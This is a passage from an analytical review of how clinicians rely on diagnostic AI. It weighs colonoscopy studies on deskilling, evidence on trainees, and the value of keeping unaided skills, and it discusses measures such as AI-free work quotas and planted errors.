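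Tracing claims to their sources takes longer still, and most checks find no error. Suppose a doctor receives 20 answers a day, one of which is wrong, and a five-minute check catches a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. Checking every answer takes 100 minutes a day and catches 0.8 errors on average, or about two hours per error caught. If a confidence signal narrowed her checks to five answers that included the wrong one 70 per cent of the time, she would spend 25 minutes a day, or about 45 minutes per error caught, but would miss 0.44 errors a day instead of 0.2.

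Whether two hours of checking is too much depends on the error. It would be worthwhile to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to correct the name of a rash that clears up by itself. An explanation that makes an answer quick to check helps more than a longer or more detailed one. If a model quoted the relevant sentence and specified which patients it applied to, a five-minute check could take 30 seconds.

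*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to confirm. This means doctors check least where they have the fewest other protections against a mistake.

### From vignettes to patients

Most of these experiments used written cases or old images, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. A written case gives the doctor the relevant facts, but in a clinic she has to get them by asking questions, examining the patient and choosing tests. Everett and colleagues add that language models are trained on many texts of this kind, which may give them an advantage they would not have with real patients.

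Doctors may be more careful when a mistake would hurt someone. They can also return to a patient, notice that the treatment is not working, and revise the diagnosis. But they are often tired or interrupted, and no experimenter has reminded them that the AI can be wrong.

The experiments also differ from practice in how often the system was wrong. Researchers planted wrong answers for 12 of Dratsch and colleagues' 40 test mammograms and for half of the vignettes for one group in the trial from Pakistan. A system that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long. With a better system, fewer patients would encounter a wrong answer, but doctors used to seeing right answers might be less likely to notice a wrong one. They could then follow a larger share of the wrong answers than doctors did in the experiments, even though fewer patients were harmed.

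Researchers have begun to test AI in more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which an AI made suggestions during spoken consultations, while doctors were still gathering information. It also reports a sign of over-reliance on the AI.

Evidence from patient care exists for an older technology, software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that the software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners. Clinicians rejected most of the mistakes, probably because many doctors can read an ECG themselves.

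## Does relying on AI erode clinicians' own skill?

If ECG software weakened doctors' ability to read ECGs, they would get worse at catching its mistakes the longer they used it. Most of the direct evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for growths. Some clinics use software that draws a box on the screen around possible growths. Staff can switch it off, so researchers can count the growths doctors find without it.

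### Deskilling, never-skilling and wrong habits

Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of use. A doctor who has found growths by eye for 25 years might get worse at it after letting software point them out. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability in training because a tool did the work. The opinion article *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* raises this worry about early-career physicians, who normally learn by doing.

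A clinician can also learn bad habits from AI software. Suppose the software spots round growths well but often misses flat ones. A clinician who gets used to the growths it marks may become quick at finding round ones but overlook flat ones, even when the software is off.

| Kind of loss | Example | Comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | An experienced doctor finds fewer growths unaided than she used to | Her unaided results before and after using AI, alongside those of doctors who never used it |
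| Never-skilling | A trainee who always had AI cannot find growths without it | Unaided results of trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it |
| Wrong habits | A doctor waits for a box to appear instead of searching | Where doctors look, and what they miss, when the AI is off |

Worse results with the AI off do not prove that a doctor has lost any ability, because she may be trying less hard. Suppose she finds growths in 30 per cent of patients before her clinic buys the AI, and later in 25 per cent on days when it is off. She may recognise growths as well as ever but search less thoroughly because she has got used to having help. She could then return to 30 per cent as soon as she decided to look harder, whereas she would need practice if she had lost the ability.

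A study could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for several months, then having them all work without it. The researchers would time the doctors' inspections and track their eyes. They would also show them recordings of bowels with known growths and pay them for each one they found. If the doctors who had used AI did worse in the clinic than the others but equally well on the paid test, the likely cause would be low effort. If they did worse on both and improved only with practice, they had probably lost ability. None of the colonoscopy studies so far has used this design.

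### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors had it on some days and not on others.

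The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the roughly three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

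| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (0.53 to 0.89), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

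A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. But several other things changed when clinicians started using the AI, so a before-and-after comparison does not support that description.

The most important change was probably in the patients. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The median age of patients in the unassisted group fell from 62 to 59. That matters because the doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those two groups, so they treated someone of 61 like someone of 85. They also did not know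 why over a third of the patients had come for the examination. Zhou's review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), concludes that some differences between the patients probably remain after adjustment. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

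Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas without being any less skilled.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest rates before the AI had the largest falls. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, including 26 of the women's patients. Subgroups this small can easily mislead, but if AI affected doctors in general, the fall should not depend so heavily on five of them.

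A loss of unaided skill alone does not easily explain the results with the AI on either. According to Zhou, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent across 44 randomised trials. If the Polish patients had stayed the same and the software had made up for any skill the doctors had lost, the rate with AI should have been at least 28.4 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, although this shortfall could be due to chance. The rates with and without AI would both be lower than expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

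From the same figures, Budzyń and colleagues draw the more worrying conclusion that AI appears to raise detection in the second period, from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, only because the unassisted rate had already fallen. They suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way. Zhou thinks that suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

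### Was it ability or effort?

Even if AI did cause the Polish fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the second period, not counting the ones left out at the start. They averaged only 39 AI-assisted examinations each in that period, which seems too few to undo nearly three decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss the possibility that skills had drifted for other reasons, but it counts equally against a rapid loss of ability from using AI.

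Their own explanation is closer to lowered effort. They think doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They support this with an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking possible growths.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel lining. They write that the Polish study shows this already happening. However, the study measured only a decline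 in finding adenomas, not an improvement in anything else.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov take the eye-tracking experiment as a sign that endoscopists using AI wait for its cues instead of searching systematically. They worry that trainees might never develop the search patterns of the best endoscopists. But the experiment tracked doctors' eye movements while the AI was on. Looking less at a screen that software is also scanning may be sensible, and it becomes a bad habit only if it continues when the software is off.

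In a published reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and say that better studies must establish whether the effect is real. They also mention research in which heavy use of automation weakened airline pilots' manual flying skills. The analogy is not close, because a pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes of a long flight, whereas the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced.

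### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase.

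The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth from the bowel lining) of five millimetres or larger. The doctors estimated the size themselves. Norway's national register uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue. It is related to the adenoma detection rate, but there is weaker evidence for it as a measure of quality.

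| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had AI, and the experienced ones did not. In the third phase, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The 36.3 per cent among inexperienced doctors overstates any lasting gain, because three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 56 examinations between them in that phase, so the better detectors counted for more in the total. When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), which is almost no change.

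Pedersen and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise of five percentage points while the AI was on. A rough calculation that treats every examination as independent gives about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a six-point fall, as large as the Polish one, among the experienced doctors. The chance was only about 60 per cent for the inexperienced doctors, because they did 476 examinations in the last phase instead of the planned 688.

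For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which counts against an effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with this one. Both studies are compatible with an odds ratio of 0.85, which would lower a detection rate of 28 per cent to about 25 per cent.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. A doctor who had started to overlook adenomas of three or four millimetres would show no change on a measure that counts only larger polyps. Between the first and last phases, the median age of the inexperienced doctors' patients also rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26 to 15 per cent. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with this disease, so the change in patients could have hidden some loss of skill.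 The published odds ratios for the last phase do not adjust for these differences.

The experienced doctors may have ignored the software's boxes and so never come to depend on them. Their detection rate did not rise when they had the software, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been less enthusiastic about using it. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. A temporary loss would fit lowered effort well, since a doctor who knows that the AI is gone for good has a reason to search carefully again. But lost ability could also return with practice. Among the experienced doctors, the examinations in the last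 phase took place on average about four months later than those with AI, which left time for either effort or ability to recover.

### Learning curves over three years

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years. There were 53 of them, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on their characteristics.

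The researchers used a running tally of successes and failures to see whether detection improved or worsened over time. They separated doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced from those with lower rates. In examinations without AI, the doctors with higher rates improved and those with lower rates did not change significantly.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong, because the study included no doctors who worked entirely without AI. Suppose three years of ordinary practice would have raised a doctor's detection rate from 30 to 36 per cent, but she reached only 33 per cent because she had AI half the time. Her results would show an improvement, even though the AI had slowed her learning. The editorial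 also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) uses figures from the same study to make a different criticism. Doctors without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, doctors could learn to search for the wrong things, but these results do not show what doctors who used the AI looked for when it was off. Another possible explanation is that more patients in the group without AI had cancer to begin with. Matching makes such a difference less likely but cannot exclude it as well as randomisation would, and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma.

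### Trainees

Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a trainee has no earlier level of skill to compare with. Her results may look good while the tool is on. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI might be a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it at the same Polish centre. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The comparison covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and the others found them in 30.3 per cent. The AI-trained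 doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are low or flat and easy to miss, with rates of 12.5 per cent against 7.1 per cent.

This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts, many of them false, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on the inspection, although times were missing for 38 per cent of examinations.

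The study covered 6,000 patients, but its key comparison is between two groups of three doctors. The doctors were not randomly assigned to these groups and may have had different teachers. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 per cent, so the three who trained with AI might have been better anyway. Even if all three outperformed every doctor in the other group, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

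Other studies that report better performance by trainees measured it while the trainees were using AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents in Italy to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The residents' scores were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another when they used AI. The researchers call this "upskilling", but it does not show that the residents had learned anything, because the AI's help alone could explain the improvement.

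Better evidence comes from tests that trainees take after learning with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two studies of medical students learning to read X-rays. Students who trained with AI became better at recognising hip fractures, especially those who started with low scores. On chest X-rays, AI-trained students did no better than the comparison group. These students practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip study, and their software was less accurate because it had to identify many kinds of abnormality.

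*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a randomised study of 12 residents learning to assess breast ultrasound. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With so few residents, the software could be a somewhat better or worse teacher than the expert.

AI may also help people learn manual skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while software showed the path an expert would take. They continued to outperform the comparison group in three sessions without this guidance, which suggests they had learned the movements. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combined 12 randomised trials of simulation training. AI-assisted training produced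 better results than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but not for clinical assessment and diagnosis. A later pilot study, *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, found that AI assistance made no significant difference to success rates among novice anaesthesiologists learning to locate a nerve.

These results show that AI can teach, but much of this software was used to help trainees learn, and never-skilling is mainly a worry about software used to get clinical work done. A resident who describes what she sees on a scan before the software points out what she missed has practised reading a scan, but if the software gives her the diagnosis first, she may only practise agreeing with it. The study by Orzeszko and colleagues is informative despite its size because the trainees learned with the same kind of software that working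 endoscopists use.

### How many clinicians are worried

In a 2026 survey in the United States, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared that AI would lead to a loss of skills. Worry seems to be less common among some doctors who use AI regularly. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists at hospitals for military veterans. About three-quarters used AI in more than 80 per cent of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and one quarter worried about relying on it too much. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap may not mean much.

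Neither survey is evidence that clinicians are losing skills. An endoscopist cannot notice her detection rate falling from 28 to 25 per cent, because she would be finding adenomas in only three fewer patients out of every 100. Doctors who are not worried may therefore be losing skill without knowing it.

### What the studies jointly support

Based on the colonoscopy studies, experienced endoscopists who use AI for some months are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill. The Polish result is compatible with such a loss, but it has several other plausible explanations, and neither the Norwegian trial nor the three-year study found a decline. Sánchez calls the Polish finding a signal that needs testing, which seems right. If AI did contribute to the Polish decline, the most likely reason is that doctors searched less carefully on days without AI while they were still used to having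 it on other days.

A smaller loss remains possible but would be hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period, roughly three times as many as the experienced Norwegian doctors did. They would need still more to allow for differences between doctors. They would also need a group that never used AI, which will be harder to find as more clinics adopt it.

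There is reasonable evidence that AI designed for teaching can help trainees build skills that last at least until they are tested without it. There is much less evidence about trainees who learn on the job with AI always on. The results from the six Polish trainees are encouraging, but the sample is very small.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to other uses of AI. An endoscopist using AI still has to steer the camera, expose the bowel lining and decide whether each marked spot is a growth, so she keeps practising most of the task. A doctor who asks a language model for a list of possible diagnoses may skip thinking of them herself. None of these studies tested whether doctors who do this for a year get worse at diagnosing patients without the model.

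## If the tools are good, does lost skill matter?

Even if a year of asking a language model for diagnoses makes doctors worse at diagnosing alone, their patients may still be better off if doctors and the model together find more disease than the doctors used to find alone. Whether the lost skill matters depends on what it would still be useful for once the model is available.

### Skills that medicine has given up

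*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes how the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, which need only small cuts. He worried that if something went wrong inside the abdomen, they would not know how to open it and repair the damage. He now says that, 15 to 20 years later, they no longer need to. The technology has improved enough for surgeons to treat many of those complications without open surgery.

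This is one surgeon's recollection, and it covers "many" complications, not all. The other complications still require someone who can open the abdomen, though not every surgeon in the hospital needs that skill. The keyhole surgeons had also replaced one manual skill with another that they could use when something went wrong, whereas a doctor who leaves the search for nodules to software doesn't gain a second way of finding them.

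Still, the example shows that a better method can be worth losing a skill for. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* treats some deskilling as an inevitable part of becoming more efficient, and gives electronic records and clinical guidelines as earlier cases.

Reliabilism supports the view that lost skill doesn't matter if the tools are good, because it implies that a flag from reliable software justifies a novice's belief as much as a veteran's. A family doctor who never learned to read retinal photographs can still have justified beliefs about them by relying on such software.

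Under a further condition in Goldman's 1979 theory, a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have stopped her from believing it. A veteran who could have recognised the spot in the man's lung as a vessel but didn't bother to look fails this condition, while a doctor who has lost the ability passes it. Losing a skill can therefore leave a doctor's beliefs justified while making more of them false, so a patient has reason to care about her skill as well as her justification.

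In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further, arguing in *JAMA* that on cognitive tasks AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, they expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while deskilling threatens doctors. The excerpt published by Khosla Ventures lists five tasks on which they think AI already rivals or outperforms doctors, including taking a patient's history and managing chronic disease.

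Two of the authors have business interests in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla founded Khosla Ventures. The argument is also partly circular. Handing work to AI would cause the deskilling, so deskilling is not an independent reason to hand over more.

### Catching the tool's mistakes

A skilled doctor can think of reasons to doubt a conclusion that an unskilled one would miss. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care doctor in Boston, gave an example in WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025). A test suggested that a patient on a ventilator had streptococcal pneumonia, and the team was ready to switch to an antibiotic that targets that bacterium. Abdulnour remembered that the same patient had had the same test result months earlier, when he treated them, and wondered whether the test was detecting the old infection. Such false positives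 occur in only 3 to 4 per cent of patients. He asked OpenEvidence, which answered that a false positive was possible. After reading its references, he kept the patient on broader antibiotics. The patient recovered enough to come off the ventilator, and later testing supported the decision.

The tool that gave the wrong result here was a laboratory test, and AI helped to correct it. But Abdulnour had to doubt the result before he could ask about it. He doubted it because he knew the patient's history, so software with access to the old records might also have flagged the result.

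Emanuel and his co-authors think doctors do more harm by overruling a good system than they prevent by catching its mistakes. Medical Economics quotes their claim that putting people in the loop to correct AI errors is likely to make the AI's performance worse. Some evidence supports this. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two did alone, especially when the AI was the stronger one.

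However, such an average doesn't show that every kind of skill is useless. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with CheXpert did better than the AI on the images where it was uncertain. A doctor who examines the patient or takes a careful history also gets evidence that image software never receives. The need for defeaters is a good reason to preserve those abilities. It is a weaker reason to preserve skill at reading images that a more accurate system has already read, unless the doctor's mistakes differ from the software's.

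Reliance may also weaken the ability to check a tool's work. Singh and colleagues describe research on programmers who relied on AI while learning a new code library. They gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading code and finding faults in it without help. If the same is true of doctors, those who rely heavily on AI will be less able than others to supervise it.

### Working without the tool

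Even good tools are sometimes unavailable, because networks fail, software updates go wrong, and some clinics never buy the software. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* discusses embryologists, who choose which embryos to transfer in fertility treatment. An embryologist who has come to rely on AI may move to a clinic that lacks the time-lapse imaging it needs, and have to assess embryos by eye. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) makes a similar point about a surgical robot that fails during an operation, and notes that pilots still practise landing by hand.

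An invented example shows how much this matters on average. Let b be the share of patients in whom doctors find a growth before they have the tool, a the share with the tool, and u the share without it once they have come to rely on it. If the tool is available for a share q of patients, reliance raises average detection only if

q × a + (1 − q) × u > b, which means q > (b − u) ÷ (a − u)

If b is 28 per cent, a is 34 per cent and u is 22 per cent, the threshold is 6 ÷ 12, so the tool must be available for more than 50 per cent of patients. The table compares doctors who lost skill with doctors who used the same tool but somehow kept their skill.

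| Tool available for | Detection, skill lost | Detection, skill kept |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of patients | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 31.0% |
| 90% | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| 99% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

If the tool is available only 40 per cent of the time, the clinic that lets skills lapse would have done better without it. At 99 per cent, keeping the skill helps fewer than one patient in 1,000. Even if the doctors' unaided rate fell to 10 per cent, the threshold would rise only to 75 per cent. As a tool becomes more dependable, unaided skill matters less as a backup, at least on average.

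Averages don't show how urgent the cases are that clinicians must handle without the tool. If the software fails, a clinic can postpone routine colonoscopies until it works again, but an emergency department has to assess a patient with a suspected clot in the lung right away. Backup skill therefore matters more in the emergency department, even if failures are rare.

The published colonoscopy rates cannot be put into the formula to get a real threshold. The Polish rates of 28.4 per cent before AI, 25.3 with it and 22.4 without it afterwards would give an impossible threshold of 207 per cent. The rates for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors would give a negative one, because their unaided rate was higher at the end than at the start. The formula requires three rates for similar patients that differ only because of the tool and the doctors' reliance on it, but in Poland the patients changed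 too. Taking the rate with AI (a) from another trial would again mix different patients, and the result would depend on which trial was used. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised trial in which this kind of software did not improve detection.

### Labels that do not come from the tool

Developers often test image software against experts' labels, so they need experts whose judgement does not depend on the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show cancer and the software flags 90 of them. Readers who learned to recognise cancer without the software find all 100, so its measured sensitivity is 90 per cent. Readers who have worked with it for years might overlook 8 of the 10 cancers that it misses. They would label 92 scans as cancer, and the software's measured sensitivity would rise to 90 out of 92, or 98 per cent, although the software had not changed. If the developers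 then used those labels to train the next version, they would teach it that the 8 overlooked cancers were healthy tissue.

This error is harder to discover than a network failure, because the readers' conclusions match the software's output. Similarly, *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* argues that routine checks are one way to find bias in an algorithm, but that embryologists can carry them out only if they can still assess embryos themselves.

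Biopsy results and later illness can replace some expert labels, but that evidence often comes late or never. For example, a fertility clinic never learns whether an embryo it discarded would have become a child.

A few dozen readers who regularly work without the software could independently label the test images for a whole country, so not every clinician would need to keep her skill for this purpose. These readers would need enough ordinary cases to stay in practice, and someone would have to pay for their slower work, which would mostly benefit other hospitals.

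### Knowing the answer and understanding it

Suppose two doctors both correctly believe that a patient with failing kidneys needs a lower dose of a blood thinner. The first read this in a language model's answer. The second also knows that the kidneys remove this drug from the body, so it builds up when they work badly. If the patient's kidneys recover the following week, the second doctor will realise that the dose may now be too low. The first doctor's belief was true and possibly justified, but it gives her no reason to check the dose again.

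Philosophers often call this the difference between true belief and understanding. Someone who understands why something is so can usually explain it and work out what would follow if the circumstances changed. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who understood that intensive care had kept patients with asthma alive would not treat their low scores as a reason to send them home.

A defender of AI can reply that software could monitor the patient's kidneys and recommend a new dose. That would protect this patient, but somebody has to foresee each change and program the system to watch for it. A better reply is that a language model can also explain how the kidneys clear the drug. A doctor who reads the explanation and checks it against what she knows may understand more than she did before.

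The value of understanding therefore doesn't justify preserving every skill. An endoscopist who spots a flat growth may struggle to explain how she recognised it, and she could lose much of that ability while still understanding how growths become cancer. The doctor who copies a dose is more at risk of losing her understanding, because she can work all day without thinking about why the dose is right.

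### Which skills to keep

In a framework published in August 2026, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society insisted on a central role for doctors, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). But the framework's objective, as quoted by TechTarget, "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Its five responsibilities include clinical judgement and preparing future physicians, and both are too broad to settle whether a radiologist must be able to read a scan alone.

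Others focus on treatment decisions. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article in which the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors must remain the ones who weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects that AI will be able to summarize messy cases accurately, but thinks Emanuel and his co-authors undervalue what doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and choosing treatments. In November, he and two other speakers discussed training at the annual meeting of the Association of American Medical Colleges. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* reports that two educators and an AI expert there urged medical schools to change their teaching quickly and focus on physicians' distinctively human skills.

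Christine Nellemann, who chairs the Danish Council on Ethics, wants doctors to keep more than that. She told the newspaper *Berlingske* that they must know their field thoroughly so that they can take over when the technology fails (Maja Mosgaard Christensen, 2026, *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens*). Nellemann compared AI to the calculator, which made people worse at mental arithmetic. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since few people regret that loss. They still need a rough sense of how large the answer should be, so that they notice when they have pressed the wrong key. Similarly, a doctor may not need to calculate chemotherapy doses by hand, as long as she can still see that a dose is ten times too high.

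Doctors also need to judge when a correct prediction calls for no action. In *When Medical AI Works Well*, the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026) argues that doctors and patients find it hard to ignore a risk once it is visible, and that a healthy person can become a "patient-in-waiting" who has test after test. *Deskilling dilemma* uses the term "moral deskilling" for a decline in doctors' ability to notice when a system's suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests or values. Doctors need this ability even when the software is accurate, because a correct prediction about disease can still lead to treatment the patient would not want.

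### How to keep them

Singh and colleagues list measures that institutions already use, such as settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to AI, and rules that make people commit to a judgement before consulting it. None of the clinical trials discussed so far tested whether doctors who followed such rules performed better without AI than doctors who didn't.

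There is a theoretical case for fixing the amount of unaided work in advance. In the mathematical model of Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, people hand over more work whenever AI outperforms them, and lose skill on what they hand over. Depending on where they start, they end up either fully skilled and not using AI, or handing over everything and having no skill left. Results can improve at first even on the second path, and better AI makes more starting points lead there. If the share of work handed over stays fixed, skill instead settles at

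(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δ × p)

where p is that share and Δ is how strongly disuse erodes skill relative to how strongly practice builds it. With Δ at 2, handing over 10 per cent of the work leaves skill at 82 per cent of its maximum, and handing over 30 per cent leaves it at 54 per cent. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show general patterns, not to predict anyone's actual skill. It does suggest that a hospital should set the share of AI-free work itself, because doctors who decide case by case will see good reasons to use the AI each time.

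Practising on patients can lower the average detection rate, however. Suppose the colonoscopy software in the invented example is available for 95 per cent of patients, and switching it off for a tenth of those patients would preserve the doctors' skill completely. The average detection rate would be 33.1 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent if the clinic let the skill lapse. Practising on recordings of old examinations would avoid this loss. Recordings don't exercise the doctor's hands, but she still steers the camera herself when the software is on. They do let her practise recognition, which the software takes over.

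Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer lets a doctor practise during ordinary work, without depriving the patient of that answer. The experiments on this method measured how well doctors did with AI, so they don't show whether the method preserves skill. It also suits some tasks better than others. A radiologist can write down her reading before she opens the software's reading, but an endoscopist sees the software's box around a suspected lesion while she is still searching, unless the makers delay it.

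A hospital could also plant errors in the software's output and reveal each one before anyone acts on it. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and the software is wrong about one in 100, she sees a real error about every other day. One planted error a day would triple the number she could catch. The hospital could also measure how often she catches them without waiting for patients' outcomes. If she caught 40 of 50, her true detection rate would probably be between about two thirds and 90 per cent. The trials with planted errors used them to measure doctors, not train them, so it is unclear whether regular exposure would help. Doctors might also learn to recognise planted errors but still miss real ones.

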